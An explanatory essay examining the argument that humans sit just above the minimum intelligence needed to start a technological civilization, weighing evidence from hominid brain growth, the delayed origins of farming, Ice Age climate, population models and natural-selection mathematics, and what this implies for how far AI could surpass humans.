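# Are humans barely above the threshold of general intelligence? The evolutionary argument and what it implies for AI

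## The argument and where it comes from

Humans are the only known species to have built a technological civilization, and one argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from how quickly they did it. On an evolutionary timescale, farming, cities, science and computers appeared almost as soon as some humans were clever enough to begin, and human brains have hardly changed since. Humanity is therefore probably close to the lowest level of intelligence at which a species can build such a civilization, and machines could end up far above it. The argument's best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some critics reply that culture made the decisive difference, or that the brain is already near a limit. Others doubt that engineers can learn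 much from evolution.

In this debate, general intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including ones the learner did not evolve or train for. For example, a child whose ancestors gathered roots for a living can learn to fly an aircraft, while a spider is very good at spinning webs but can learn little else. The threshold is the lowest level of this ability at which a species can start a technological civilization, and the threshold claim is that humans are only slightly above it.

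### The seven steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A technological civilization requires some minimum of intelligence in the species that starts it.
2. The intelligence of hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) rose gradually.
3. Civilization followed soon after some hominids reached the minimum.
4. Human brains have changed little since then.
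5. So humans today are near the minimum.
6. The minimum for starting a civilization is unlikely to lie near the maximum that is possible.
7. So AI could far exceed humans.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to a magazine-style survey question, calls human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. Modern humans may not have been the only species with enough of it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defines "human-like" intelligence as the kind needed to build an advanced civilization, and raises the possibility that Neanderthals also had it and that modern humans drove them to extinction. If so, at least two species reached the minimum, which makes it harder to say which hominid reached it first and when.

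The gradual rise in step 2 matters because a species that gets smarter in small increments cannot be far above the minimum when it first crosses it. Any surplus has to build up later, either before civilization starts or after. So the argument works only if civilization started soon after the crossing and intelligence has changed little since.

Step 6 is a claim about headroom, the distance between human ability and the highest ability that biology or machines could reach. Fossils can't settle it, because it concerns what is possible. Miles defends the opposite view in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book on the subject, quotes a more cautious doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He suspects that exponentially growing complexity may set a limit on any intelligence, human or artificial, and that this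 could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Someone who agrees with him can accept steps 1 to 5 and still reject the conclusion.

A reader can also reject the threshold claim and still expect machines to surpass people. Brundage reports that Bostrom credits digital minds with advantages that have nothing to do with hominids, since their owners can copy them, edit them and add memory. The evolutionary argument would add a reason to think that the human level is not special, and that AI progress therefore has no particular reason to slow down there.

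### Selection, brains and dates

Natural selection requires only that members of a species differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that carriers of certain gene variants leave more surviving offspring than others do. Those variants then become more common. An individual's fitness is its expected reproductive success, which biologists usually measure relative to the population. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets the population's average fitness at 1 and writes the average fitness of a helpful mutation's carriers as 1 + *s*. If *s* = 0.03, carriers leave 3 percent more offspring than average. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it.

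Natural selection favours a cleverer brain only if it leads to more offspring despite the extra energy it uses. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the human brain at 2 percent of body weight, 20 percent of oxygen use and 25 percent of glucose use. An ancestor who could have worked out geometry would not have passed on that ability if the brain's need for calories made them starve in a bad winter before they had children.

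The argument depends on distinguishing several ways a brain can improve. It can get bigger, its neurons can fire faster, or it can learn more because its owner grew up among people who knew more. Its neural algorithm can also change, meaning the way it learns and computes, whatever its size, speed or education. A baby born 10,000 years ago and a baby born today may well have the same neural algorithm, even though today's baby will be taught things that nobody knew then, such as long division.

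The dates below are approximate.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 to 7 million | The earliest members of the human line, after its split from the chimpanzee line |
| 2.5 million | The Palaeolithic, the age of stone tools and foraging, begins |
| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus* |
| 300,000 | The oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens* |
| 130,000 to 110,000 | A warm interval between two glacial periods, with no known farming |
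| 12,000 | The last glacial period ends, and farming begins around this time |
| 6,000 | Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, is a trading village; a thousand years later it is the heart of a city-state |

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. That gap is short compared with the roughly five million years since the chimpanzee split, but it covers some 96 percent of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. Whether civilization came "soon" after hominids reached the minimum intelligence for it therefore depends on when they reached it, and no fossil shows that directly.

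### From a blog comment to a book

The argument was circulating on LessWrong before it appeared in print. The post *Humans are not automatically strategic* says that people seldom choose the actions that would achieve their stated goals because "humans are only just on the cusp of general intelligence." In 2010, a reader supported this claim by replying that hardly any evolutionary time has passed since the smartest humans crossed that threshold, so we should expect humans to be about as stupid as a species can be while some of its members are still able to transform the world.

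That version is about the smartest members of the species, while later versions tend to be about the species as a whole. The difference matters. If a few unusual people made the decisive inventions and everyone else copied them, then reaching the threshold depends on how intelligent the smartest members are, and the average person could be well short of the intelligence it took to invent agriculture.

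By 2012 the essayist Gwern had a variant of the argument, which *How minimal is our intelligence?* describes and then disputes. If civilization had been possible at a lower IQ, people would now be facing the same problems with that lower IQ. On this view, we should expect civilized life to be full of problems humans find hard, because a species that found them easy would have built its civilization earlier.

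The post argues in response that intelligence may have had little to do with the timing. Cities need grain that keeps for years, and grain farming needs a stable climate. The previous period of stable climate began about 130,000 years ago, and no civilization arose during it. People may not have been intelligent enough then, but the post proposes another cause. It reports that about 80,000 years ago, humans acquired a gene that let them make a fatty acid essential to brain development from foods other than fish. They could then leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa and reach the Fertile Crescent, which had an unusual variety of storable grains. On this account, people with all of today's intelligence-related gene variants would not have started building civilization much sooner.

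The general point is a serious challenge to step 3, because a long delay caused by climate or diet would give intelligence time to rise well above the minimum. The specific explanation involving the gene is weaker. *Homo sapiens* fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, at the western end of the Fertile Crescent, are roughly 100,000 years old, so some people had reached the region before the supposed change in diet. Also, a lack of evidence that people became more intelligent in the meantime doesn't show that they didn't.

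Yudkowsky's 2013 report used hominid evolution for a different purpose, to estimate how much a mind can gain by using its cognitive improvements to improve itself further. He observed that humanity made all its gains from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge its brains, speed up its neurons or improve the low-level algorithms of its neural circuitry. This is an application of step 4. An AI that could do those things should grow in ability along a much steeper curve than human civilization has.

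The line most people remember comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (July 2014), which describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and explains that they filled the niche because they got there first. Goodreads includes the line in its reader-collected *Superintelligence Quotes*. According to Brundage, Bostrom also followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The evolutionary argument does not fully support the phrase "stupidest possible". At best, arriving first makes it likely that a species is near the minimum, since a less intelligent species that never got the chance could also have started a technological civilization.

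Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a blog post of a few paragraphs from March 2018, is the most compact full statement of the argument. It estimates that evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to turn the brains of rat-like animals into chimpanzee brains, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. (Chimpanzee brains stand in here for those of the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans.) Evolution moving that fast was unlikely to stop just as civilization began. Civilization developed faster than brains could evolve, and the 12,000 years since the first farms are too few for evolution to have added anything noticeable. The post then argues that the minimum intelligence needed for civilization is unlikely to also be the maximum that physics permits.

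### Two claims about unchanged brains

Technically Exists relies on two facts to show that brains have not changed much: human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly, and little time has passed since farming began. Both fall under what may be called the stagnation claim, the idea that neural algorithms have barely changed since they evolved. The two facts place the period of little change at very different times and support different conclusions, though they are easy to confuse.

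The *Homo sapiens* version, which step 4 requires, is that human brains have not improved in any important way since the species crossed the threshold. This has to cover size and fine-tuning as well as algorithms, because a gain in any of them would move humans further above the minimum. Yudkowsky notes that a 2007 paper by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues complicates this, because it gives molecular evidence that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since the start of agriculture. He thinks much of that change may have gone into digesting milk and wheat or adjusting skin colour to latitude, but he allows that some of the progress of the last ten thousand years could be due to biological evolution.

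The primate-brain version traces the basic circuits much further back, to earlier primates or perhaps earlier mammals, and holds that the human line mostly got more of them. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. He describes human brains as looking like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments, but hardly any change in gross anatomy.

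The primate-brain version could be true even if humans are well above the threshold. Suppose that hominids crossed it a million years ago, that a harsh climate then kept them from farming, and that their brains kept growing without any new kind of circuit. Humans would then have a million years of brain growth beyond the minimum. The primate-brain version could also be false even if humans are near the threshold, as the argument claims. Suppose that a new kind of circuit appeared 300,000 years ago, was just sufficient for civilization, and has not changed since. Enlarging a copy of a chimpanzee's brain would then not produce general intelligence.

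So old circuits are poor evidence that humans are near the minimum for general intelligence. They do bear on how hard it is to build a human-level machine, and Yudkowsky uses them to argue that it would be surprising if engineers could reproduce the old circuits but not the comparatively small additions that came later. It is less clear what they imply about how far machines could surpass humans. Circuits may stay the same for millions of years because selection is too slow to redesign them, which would leave engineers plenty to improve, or because they were already about as good as circuits get.

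### The threshold for civilization and the threshold for understanding

The phrase "cusp of general intelligence" is ambiguous in another way. *Humans are not automatically strategic* is about individuals, and guesses that perhaps 5 percent of people reason abstractly enough to see why certain rules for pursuing goals are useful once someone points them out. Bostrom's sentence is about what a species needs to start a civilization. Some people instead mean the point at which a mind can understand anything that can be understood at all.

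Computers offer a model for that last idea. A machine with a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Beyond that point, better computers are faster and have more memory, but there is no program that only they could ever run. If minds have a similar point and humans are past it, humans could in principle reach any idea, however long it takes.

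A species could be past one of these thresholds and short of the other. Building steam engines doesn't require the capacity to understand everything, and flawless reasoners without hands might never build anything. Humans could therefore be barely capable of civilization but fully capable of understanding, which would change the meaning of step 7. An AI might think a million times faster than a person, hold far more in mind at once and make fewer mistakes, but a patient human could still follow any one of its proofs to the end. If there is no threshold for understanding, or if humans fall short of it, they would be unable to understand some of what an AI knew, however much time they had.

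## Why the first technological species would be near the minimum

The claim that humans are close to the threshold for civilization depends on culture changing much faster than genes. Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to raise a species' intelligence, while people can improve their tools, crops and institutions within a lifetime and teach their children the result. A species that becomes able to start a civilization should therefore build one before its brains have changed much. By this argument, the first species to cross the threshold will still be close to it when it has cities and computers.

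Yudkowsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson's rough dates for when growth switched to a faster mode: 2 million years ago with the first humans, 10,000 years ago with farming, and 200 years ago with industry. The step from farming to industry took only about 400 human generations.

### Rate times delay

Two numbers decide how far above the threshold a species ends up. The genetic rate is how much its ability rises per thousand years. The delay is the time between the moment it first has enough ability and the moment civilization takes off. Multiplying them gives the overshoot:

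overshoot = genetic rate × delay

We can't measure the intelligence of extinct hominids, so brain volume has to serve as a crude proxy. Hominid brains grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres 3 million years ago to an average of about 1,350 today. On average, they gained 0.3 cubic centimetres, or about six drops of water, every thousand years.

| Delay (years) | Overshoot (cubic centimetres) | Share of today's brain | Share of the 3-million-year rise |
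|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 3.6 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 2% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 90 | 7% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 22% | 33% |

A delay of 12,000 years, about as long as farming has existed, leaves a species almost exactly at the minimum brain size. A delay of 300,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, leaves its brain above the minimum by 7 percent of a modern brain's size, which is less than the variation among living people. As Yudkowsky points out, a brain 25 percent larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

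The last column holds for any measure of ability that rises steadily. If ability improves steadily for 3 million years, the most recent 300,000 years account for a tenth of the total gain, whether the measure is brain volume or anything else.

The rate of increase is easy to dispute. Yudkowsky puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If the common ancestor had a brain like a chimpanzee's, brains have grown by about 1,000 cubic centimetres in the 5 to 7 million years since the split, and a delay of 300,000 years gives an overshoot of only 43 to 61 cubic centimetres. But the rate may have been higher than average at times. If ability rose three times as fast as usual during the delay, the overshoot would be equivalent to 270 cubic centimetres, a fifth of a modern brain. Brain volume itself probably didn't rise that fast. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than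 people today, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that selection for bigger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history.

A bigger problem is that brain volume may not reflect most of what determines intelligence. Among living people, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured intelligence, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation, and good childhood nutrition could be raising both. Yudkowsky thinks that better neural algorithms explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that if making an early hominid's brain four times larger had been enough, evolution would have produced human-level intelligence much sooner, since organs can change size quickly. A species could therefore become much more intelligent during a long delay without its skulls showing any sign of it.

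### The long wait for farming

The other input is the delay. If the first *Homo sapiens* were already capable of civilization, some 288,000 years passed before humans did much farming. Technically Exists measures the delay from the first farms, which assumes that people became capable of civilization just as farming began.

Farming began independently in many places, which makes that assumption hard to keep. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, count about ten independent origins. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts eleven or more, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* counts up to 19, between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago. Each region began with its own plants. In eastern North America, for example,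 people domesticated sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash thousands of years before maize reached them from Mexico.

The ancestors of these American farmers had parted from those of the first Near Eastern farmers tens of thousands of years earlier, so a gene variant that arose in the Near East 12,000 years ago could not have helped them grow sunflowers. Unless the same improvement evolved in many places at nearly the same time, people had the ability to farm before they spread out, and at least a few tens of thousands of years passed before they used it. A delay of 40,000 years gives an overshoot of 12 cubic centimetres, still under 1 percent.

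Archaeologists might have missed some older farms, but evidence from plant viruses suggests that they haven't missed farming on a large scale. *The Prehistory of Potyviruses* uses genetic differences to date the major diversification of one group of these viruses to within about the last 11,500 years, the same period as agriculture. That fits a world with few crops before then, though it doesn't rule out scattered gardens.

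So what were people waiting for? Unless it was better brains, they may have passed the minimum long before.

### Ice Age weather

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible until the last glacial period ended. Ice cores from Greenland show that the climate of that period swung sharply, over timescales from a decade to a millennium. The swings also reached places where people farm today. Water temperatures estimated from sediments off California vary by about 8 °C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene, the warm and steady period that began 11,600 years ago.

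Even now, weather destroys about 10 percent of a typical country's crops. If conditions at lower latitudes varied as much as those in Greenland, floods and droughts that farmers now expect once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can get a village through a winter but not through several failed harvests in a row. Hunter-gatherers could switch to whichever plants were doing well that year, while farmers would have had to commit to a few species and spend generations learning to live on them. By the time they had learned, the climate and the plants it supported would have changed.

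Low carbon dioxide also made farming harder during the glacial period. The air contained about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow poorly at the lower level. *Uncooling the planet* describes experiments in which the wild ancestors of crops also grew poorly at low carbon dioxide, and concludes that planting would have offered little advantage over foraging.

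The Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, come close to a natural experiment. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When a cold, erratic climate returned for about a thousand years, they went back to a mobile life. After the cold ended, their successors began to domesticate the same plants. Carbon dioxide had kept rising through the cold spell, so unstable weather is a likelier reason than low carbon dioxide for the return to mobile life. None of these changes in how people lived requires a genetic explanation.

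Climate could also have set the date in another way. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* proposes that more extreme seasons forced people to settle down and store food for the lean months, and that settled life then led to farming. *Let's go fishing* reports no consensus on the causes of agriculture, but growing evidence that people were cultivating wild cereals before the Ice Age ended. Those people were probably already intelligent enough to farm.

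Climate explains less about the time before the last glacial period. Some records suggest that the weather was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, almost as long as the Holocene so far, and carbon dioxide stayed high for even longer. Other records show a more variable climate. Richerson and colleagues think that people then probably lacked both the cognitive and the cultural capacity to develop agriculture, because their tools and habits were still archaic. When they wrote, the oldest accepted fossils of modern humans dated from about 130,000 years ago, so they didn't have to explain a wait of almost 300,000 years.

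Their account is therefore more favourable to the threshold claim than it first appears. Climate holds farming back, but only for people who became capable of it after the previous warm period. The delay is then less than about 115,000 years, and the overshoot is at most 35 cubic centimetres. The weak point is the judgement about archaic behaviour, because we would expect simple tools both from people who lacked the ability to make better ones and from people who had the ability but had not yet invented them.

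### Too few people to keep a skill alive

An older theory blamed population. Hunter-gatherers slowly filled the land, the theory goes, until hunger forced them to farm. Richerson and colleagues test it with the logistic equation, a standard model in which a population *N* grows at its natural rate *r* until it approaches the number *K* that the land can feed:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

If the Old World could support 100 million hunter-gatherers, a population of 10,000 growing by at most 1 percent a year would reach 99 percent of that number in about 1,400 years. People had tens of thousands of years, enough time to run short of land many times over, so a slow build-up of hunger can't explain the date.

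Population could still matter for a different reason, because a group has to be large enough to preserve what it knows. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than their teacher, and the typical shortfall, *α*, is larger for harder skills. But copying also has a random element, whose spread is *β*, so that now and then a learner does better. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill in a group of *N* people changes each generation by

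−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If the result is negative, the group gradually loses the skill, however intelligent its members are. A group needs about 83 people to keep the skill when *α* is five times *β*, and about 1,700 when *α* is eight times *β*.

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) extends this model to a hundred groups linked by migration. In the simulations, skills accumulated further where groups lived closer together, and more migration had the same effect as larger groups. The model could explain why some 100,000 years passed between the first people with modern skeletons and the lasting appearance of art, ornaments and complex tools. These appear in southern Africa between about 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, vanish, and then reappear for good from about 40,000 years ago, a pattern we would not expect if people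 had first needed a new gene to make them.

To test the idea, Powell and his co-authors used genetic estimates of past populations. They took the population density in Europe 45,000 years ago, when the full set of modern behaviours appeared there, and estimated when other regions had reached it. Africa south of the Sahara reached it about 101,000 years ago, not long before the first beads and engravings. The Middle East and North Africa also fit fairly well. Southern Asia does not, since it reached that density about 20,000 years before the behaviours appear. The genetic estimates show no fall in population when the African finds disappear, although the method could have missed one. The estimate for Europe, about 2,900 people in the geneticists' sense of a breeding population, has a range from 280 to almost 16,000, so a rough match of dates is weak support for the idea.

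Some evidence comes from living societies. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues looked at 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). Earlier tests of the same prediction had given conflicting results, and archaeologists still argue about whether population size explains much of the prehistoric record.

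The archaeologist Richard Klein attributes modern behaviour to a genetic change in the brain about 50,000 years ago, a rival view that the archaeology news site Stone Pages presented alongside Powell's results in 2009. Klein's date would suit the timing argument well, because it shortens the delay before farming to less than 40,000 years. But Powell and his co-authors object that people had already begun to leave Africa by then, so the new variant would have had to spread around the world after them. The older finds from southern Africa don't fit Klein's view either. Powell's model doesn't rule out such a change, and it assumes the mental abilities that make invention possible.

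### Slow accumulation of knowledge

The time people needed to learn about plants probably doesn't explain why farming began so late. The archaeologist Robert Braidwood proposed something like this explanation in 1960, but his own excavations in the Near East are evidence against it. People there went from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled farming villages in about 4,000 years. Richerson and colleagues contrast this with the 30,000 years before the Holocene, when people with fully modern behaviour made almost no progress towards agriculture, although they had enough time to complete the Near Eastern transition seven times.

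Knowledge can also accumulate slowly for other reasons. A harsh climate keeps populations small and scattered, which makes them more likely to lose knowledge. People also had to invent basic tools for processing plants before they could farm, and those tools existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, divide human history into two stages. The capacity for cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, evolved over the past several hundred thousand years, and large, complex societies came later. During the first stage, genes and culture were changing together. For part of the long gap between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farm, people may therefore still have been improving toward the threshold.

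### The most able few

In Henrich's model, the pace of progress depends on the most skilled person in the group. The threshold may also depend on the most able people if civilization relies on a few inventors. If a decisive step requires someone 3 standard deviations above the average, and ability follows a bell curve, about 0.13 percent of people qualify. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the same level of ability is only 2 above it, and about 2.3 percent qualify, some 17 times as many.

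In a population of 10,000, that is the difference between 13 or 14 such people and about 230. A species could also reach 230 by growing to about 170,000 people without becoming any more intelligent. So the threshold for average intelligence depends on population size. A small, scattered species needs a higher average than a large, well-connected one.

The effect is stronger for rarer talents. Moving the average from 4 to 3 standard deviations below the requirement multiplies the number of qualified people by about 43. A population of 3,000 would produce someone at least 4 standard deviations above its average roughly once in ten generations, and that person's discovery might well be lost when they died. These figures assume that the bell curve holds far from the average, which is uncertain, and the argument also assumes that others can copy what the inventor did.

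This means a species can pass the threshold without genetic change. When Holocene conditions allowed populations to grow, the required average intelligence fell, possibly well below the level people had already reached. If so, they were suddenly far above the minimum even though their brains had not changed.

The formula can handle this if the delay is counted from when some ancestor first had enough ability to start a civilization, given a Holocene climate and room for a Holocene population. Nobody knows when that was. Older hominids had little chance to show such ability, because the four warm periods before the Holocene seem to have been short peaks, while the Holocene has stayed steadily warm for more than 11,000 years.

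### What survives a long delay

Defenders of the threshold claim can grant nearly all of this, because even a delay of 300,000 years is short compared with hominid evolution. It is a tenth of the 3 million years in which brain volume tripled, and 4 to 6 percent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. If bad weather, sparse populations and forgotten skills held civilization back for the whole lifetime of *Homo sapiens*, 90 percent of the period of brain growth would still have passed before humans reached the minimum.

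The reply fails if the ability is much older than the species. If Neanderthals too could have started a civilization, the simplest explanation is that they and modern humans inherited the ability from a common ancestor, who lived more than 500,000 years ago. Brain volume would then have overshot the minimum by at least 150 cubic centimetres, a sixth of its rise over 3 million years. If hominids were capable a million years ago, the overshoot is a third of that rise, and it becomes harder to describe modern humans as "near the minimum".

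The timing argument suggests that humans are probably in the upper part of the hominid range but not far above the threshold, if their ancestors crossed it within the last few hundred thousand years and ability did not rise unusually fast afterwards. It assumes that ability rose steadily, so that only a small part of the rise came after the crossing. If a late change in how brains learn mattered more than all the earlier growth in brain volume, most of the gain could have come in the last tenth of the time.

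## How natural selection searches, and how fast it can change a brain

How far humans are above the threshold depends partly on how fast selection can make a species more intelligent. People could have become noticeably cleverer since farming began if a few hundred generations are enough, but should have nearly the same natural ability as the first farmers if it takes hundreds of thousands of years. The speed depends on the kind of change, because selection can quickly make existing gene variants more common but takes very long to build new machinery.

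### What selection improves

People often describe evolution as an optimiser, a process that tries many designs and keeps the ones that score best. Whether this is accurate matters because engineers would have little left to improve if selection reliably found the best possible brain.

The mathematics starts with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the average value of a trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

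change in average = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its relative fitness, and Δ*z* is the average difference between its offspring and itself. The first part is a covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second is an average that covers changes between parent and child, such as those caused by mutation. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant, carriers leave 3 percent more offspring than everyone else, and offspring inherit the variant exactly. Carriers then make up 50.7 percent of the next generation. The equation holds for any trait, but it doesn't predict which traits will increase fitness.

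Forty years earlier, Ronald Fisher had published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that natural selection raises average fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) shows that this follows from the Price equation if the trait is the heritable part of fitness. By Fisher's theorem, if heritable differences in fitness have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the variance is 0.01, and selection adds 1 percent to average fitness in a generation. A variance can't be negative, so selection's contribution never lowers fitness.

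Average fitness can still fall, because the theorem covers only part of the change. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* separates the change into two parts. One comes from fitter types becoming more common, and it equals the variance. The other comes from changes in how well each type does as the population around it changes, and it can be negative. In Gardner's example, selfish individuals have more offspring than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads. Everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls.

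Intelligence could spread in the same way. If clever apes get more food by outwitting other apes, selection favours cleverness. Once all the apes are equally clever, none of them gets more food than before, but their bigger brains need more energy, so selection would have lowered average fitness while raising intelligence.

Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, identifies another restriction. The theorem deals only with selection that pushes a trait in one direction, and leaves out selection that keeps a trait near a middle value, as when very small and very large babies are both less likely to survive.

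### Whether selection finds the best design

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that theory alone can't supply a general rule that selection maximises fitness. He considers rules about a population's average fitness and rules about individuals, covering both where evolution stops and which way it moves, and finds counterexamples to all of them. In Patrick Moran's 1964 model with two genes, for instance, selection lowers average fitness and evolution stops well short of the best available combination.

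The sickle-cell variant is a real example. People with one copy resist malaria, while people with two copies get sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, one copy is best. But if everyone had one copy, a quarter of their children would have none and a quarter would have two. Sexual reproduction breaks up the best combination in a single generation, and selection can't prevent this unless a new mutation offers a different way to resist malaria.

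The biologist Alan Grafen has spent years defending the language of optimisation. His paper *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* describes a gulf between biologists who assume that selection leads to something close to the optimum and those who think that no sense of fitness can usefully be said to be optimised. To bridge it, Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, connected Price's equation to the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. An optimisation program is a list of possible strategies together with a quantity to maximise. Grafen proved that every individual follows the best strategy if and only if selection has nothing to act on and no other strategy on the list would spread if it appeared.

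Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show much about real populations. The proofs assume no mutations, the same environment for all individuals, and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its strategy is. They also describe a state in which selection changes nothing, but a population need not settle there. A population in which everyone had one copy of the sickle-cell variant would be in such a state and would leave it in the next generation. Grafen himself has drawn attention to cases like this. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he attributes the view that nothing is maximised to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximisation means.

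Birch recommends showing, trait by trait, that the conditions for optimisation held. He discusses the biologist Peter Hammerstein's comparison of an evolving population to a streetcar. The population makes temporary stops, which depend on the details of its genes, before it reaches a final stop where its traits are the best available. It gets there only if conditions stay the same for long enough and mutations keep removing the genetic obstacles. Human ancestors kept moving into new environments and ways of living, and their brains tripled in size in 3 million years, so there is little reason to think they had reached the final stop when farming began.

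In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of treating every trait as the best solution to some problem. They complained that biologists would divide an organism into parts, make up a story about what each part was for, and make up another if the first turned out to be wrong. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features are by-products, which they compared to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that builders get whenever they set a dome on arches. The ability to learn calculus is a plausible by-product, since no prehistoric person had more children because of it.

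Gardner replies that such critics mistake a research method for a hypothesis. Biologists work out what an organism would be like if it were perfectly suited to its circumstances, then compare that with the real organism. A large mismatch usually means they have missed something about how the organism lives. Gardner grants that organisms are imperfect. This is a good defence of the method, but assuming perfection to make predictions is not evidence that the human brain is perfect. Even a perfectly adapted brain would be adapted for leaving offspring, which is a different goal from intelligence.

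### The spread of a single mutation

Most helpful mutations disappear. A new mutation starts in one individual, who may die young or happen not to pass it on. If carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others, the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population (reaches fixation) is about 2*s*. Even a mutation that gives carriers 3 percent more offspring, which is a lot for one mutation, has only about a 6 percent chance.

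If a beneficial mutation succeeds, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, where *s* is the reproductive advantage it gives. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage would take 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, almost twice as long as farming has existed. To spread within the 480 generations since farming began, the mutation would need an advantage of about 5.5 percent.

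The logarithm appears because a mutation spreads exponentially at first. With a 3 percent advantage, the number of carriers doubles about every 23 generations. Spreading from one carrier to half the population takes roughly half the total time, and the old variant takes about as long to disappear from the other half. A larger population therefore adds little time. Increasing the population from 100,000 to 500,000 lengthens the spread from 768 generations to 875.

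The wait for the mutation to appear can be even longer. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters in each generation, a particular error turns up about once in 100 generations. If each appearance has a 6 percent chance of success, the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, or 42,000 years. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) puts the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* at around 10,000. In a population that small, the average wait would be more than 4 million years. It would be much shorter if many different errors had the same useful effect, as they often might.

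A variant that some people already have can spread sooner, because it doesn't have to arise first and has already survived the early stage when so few individuals carried it that it could easily have been lost. If 1 percent of a population carries it and it gives the same 3 percent advantage, it can reach 90 percent in about 230 generations, or less than 6,000 years. Farming has existed long enough for that to happen twice.

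### Variation that people already carry

Many traits depend on a large number of genes, each with a small effect. Animal breeders can change such a trait without waiting for any mutation, because the animals already differ. They predict the result with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* measures the strength of selection as the gap between the trait's average in the whole population and its average among the parents, with more weight given to parents who have more offspring. *h*² is the heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes whose effects add together. *R* is the response, the change in the trait's average in the next generation. The equation is closely related to Price's equation. In Gardner's version, the change due to natural selection equals the heritable variance in a trait multiplied by how steeply fitness rises with that trait.

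Suppose heritability is 0.5 and selection is 0.05 standard deviations per generation, so people one standard deviation above average have 5 percent more children. The average then rises by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, or 12 standard deviations over 480 generations if the variation and the selection both last. The table shows the result for weaker selection.

| Extra children per standard deviation | *S* per generation | Rise over 480 generations (standard deviations) |
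|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| 0.4% | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Twelve standard deviations is an enormous change, equivalent to adding more than 80 centimetres to men's height. Selection rarely stays that strong and steady for that long, because circumstances change and because increasing a trait eventually does harm. For example, babies with larger heads are harder to give birth to.

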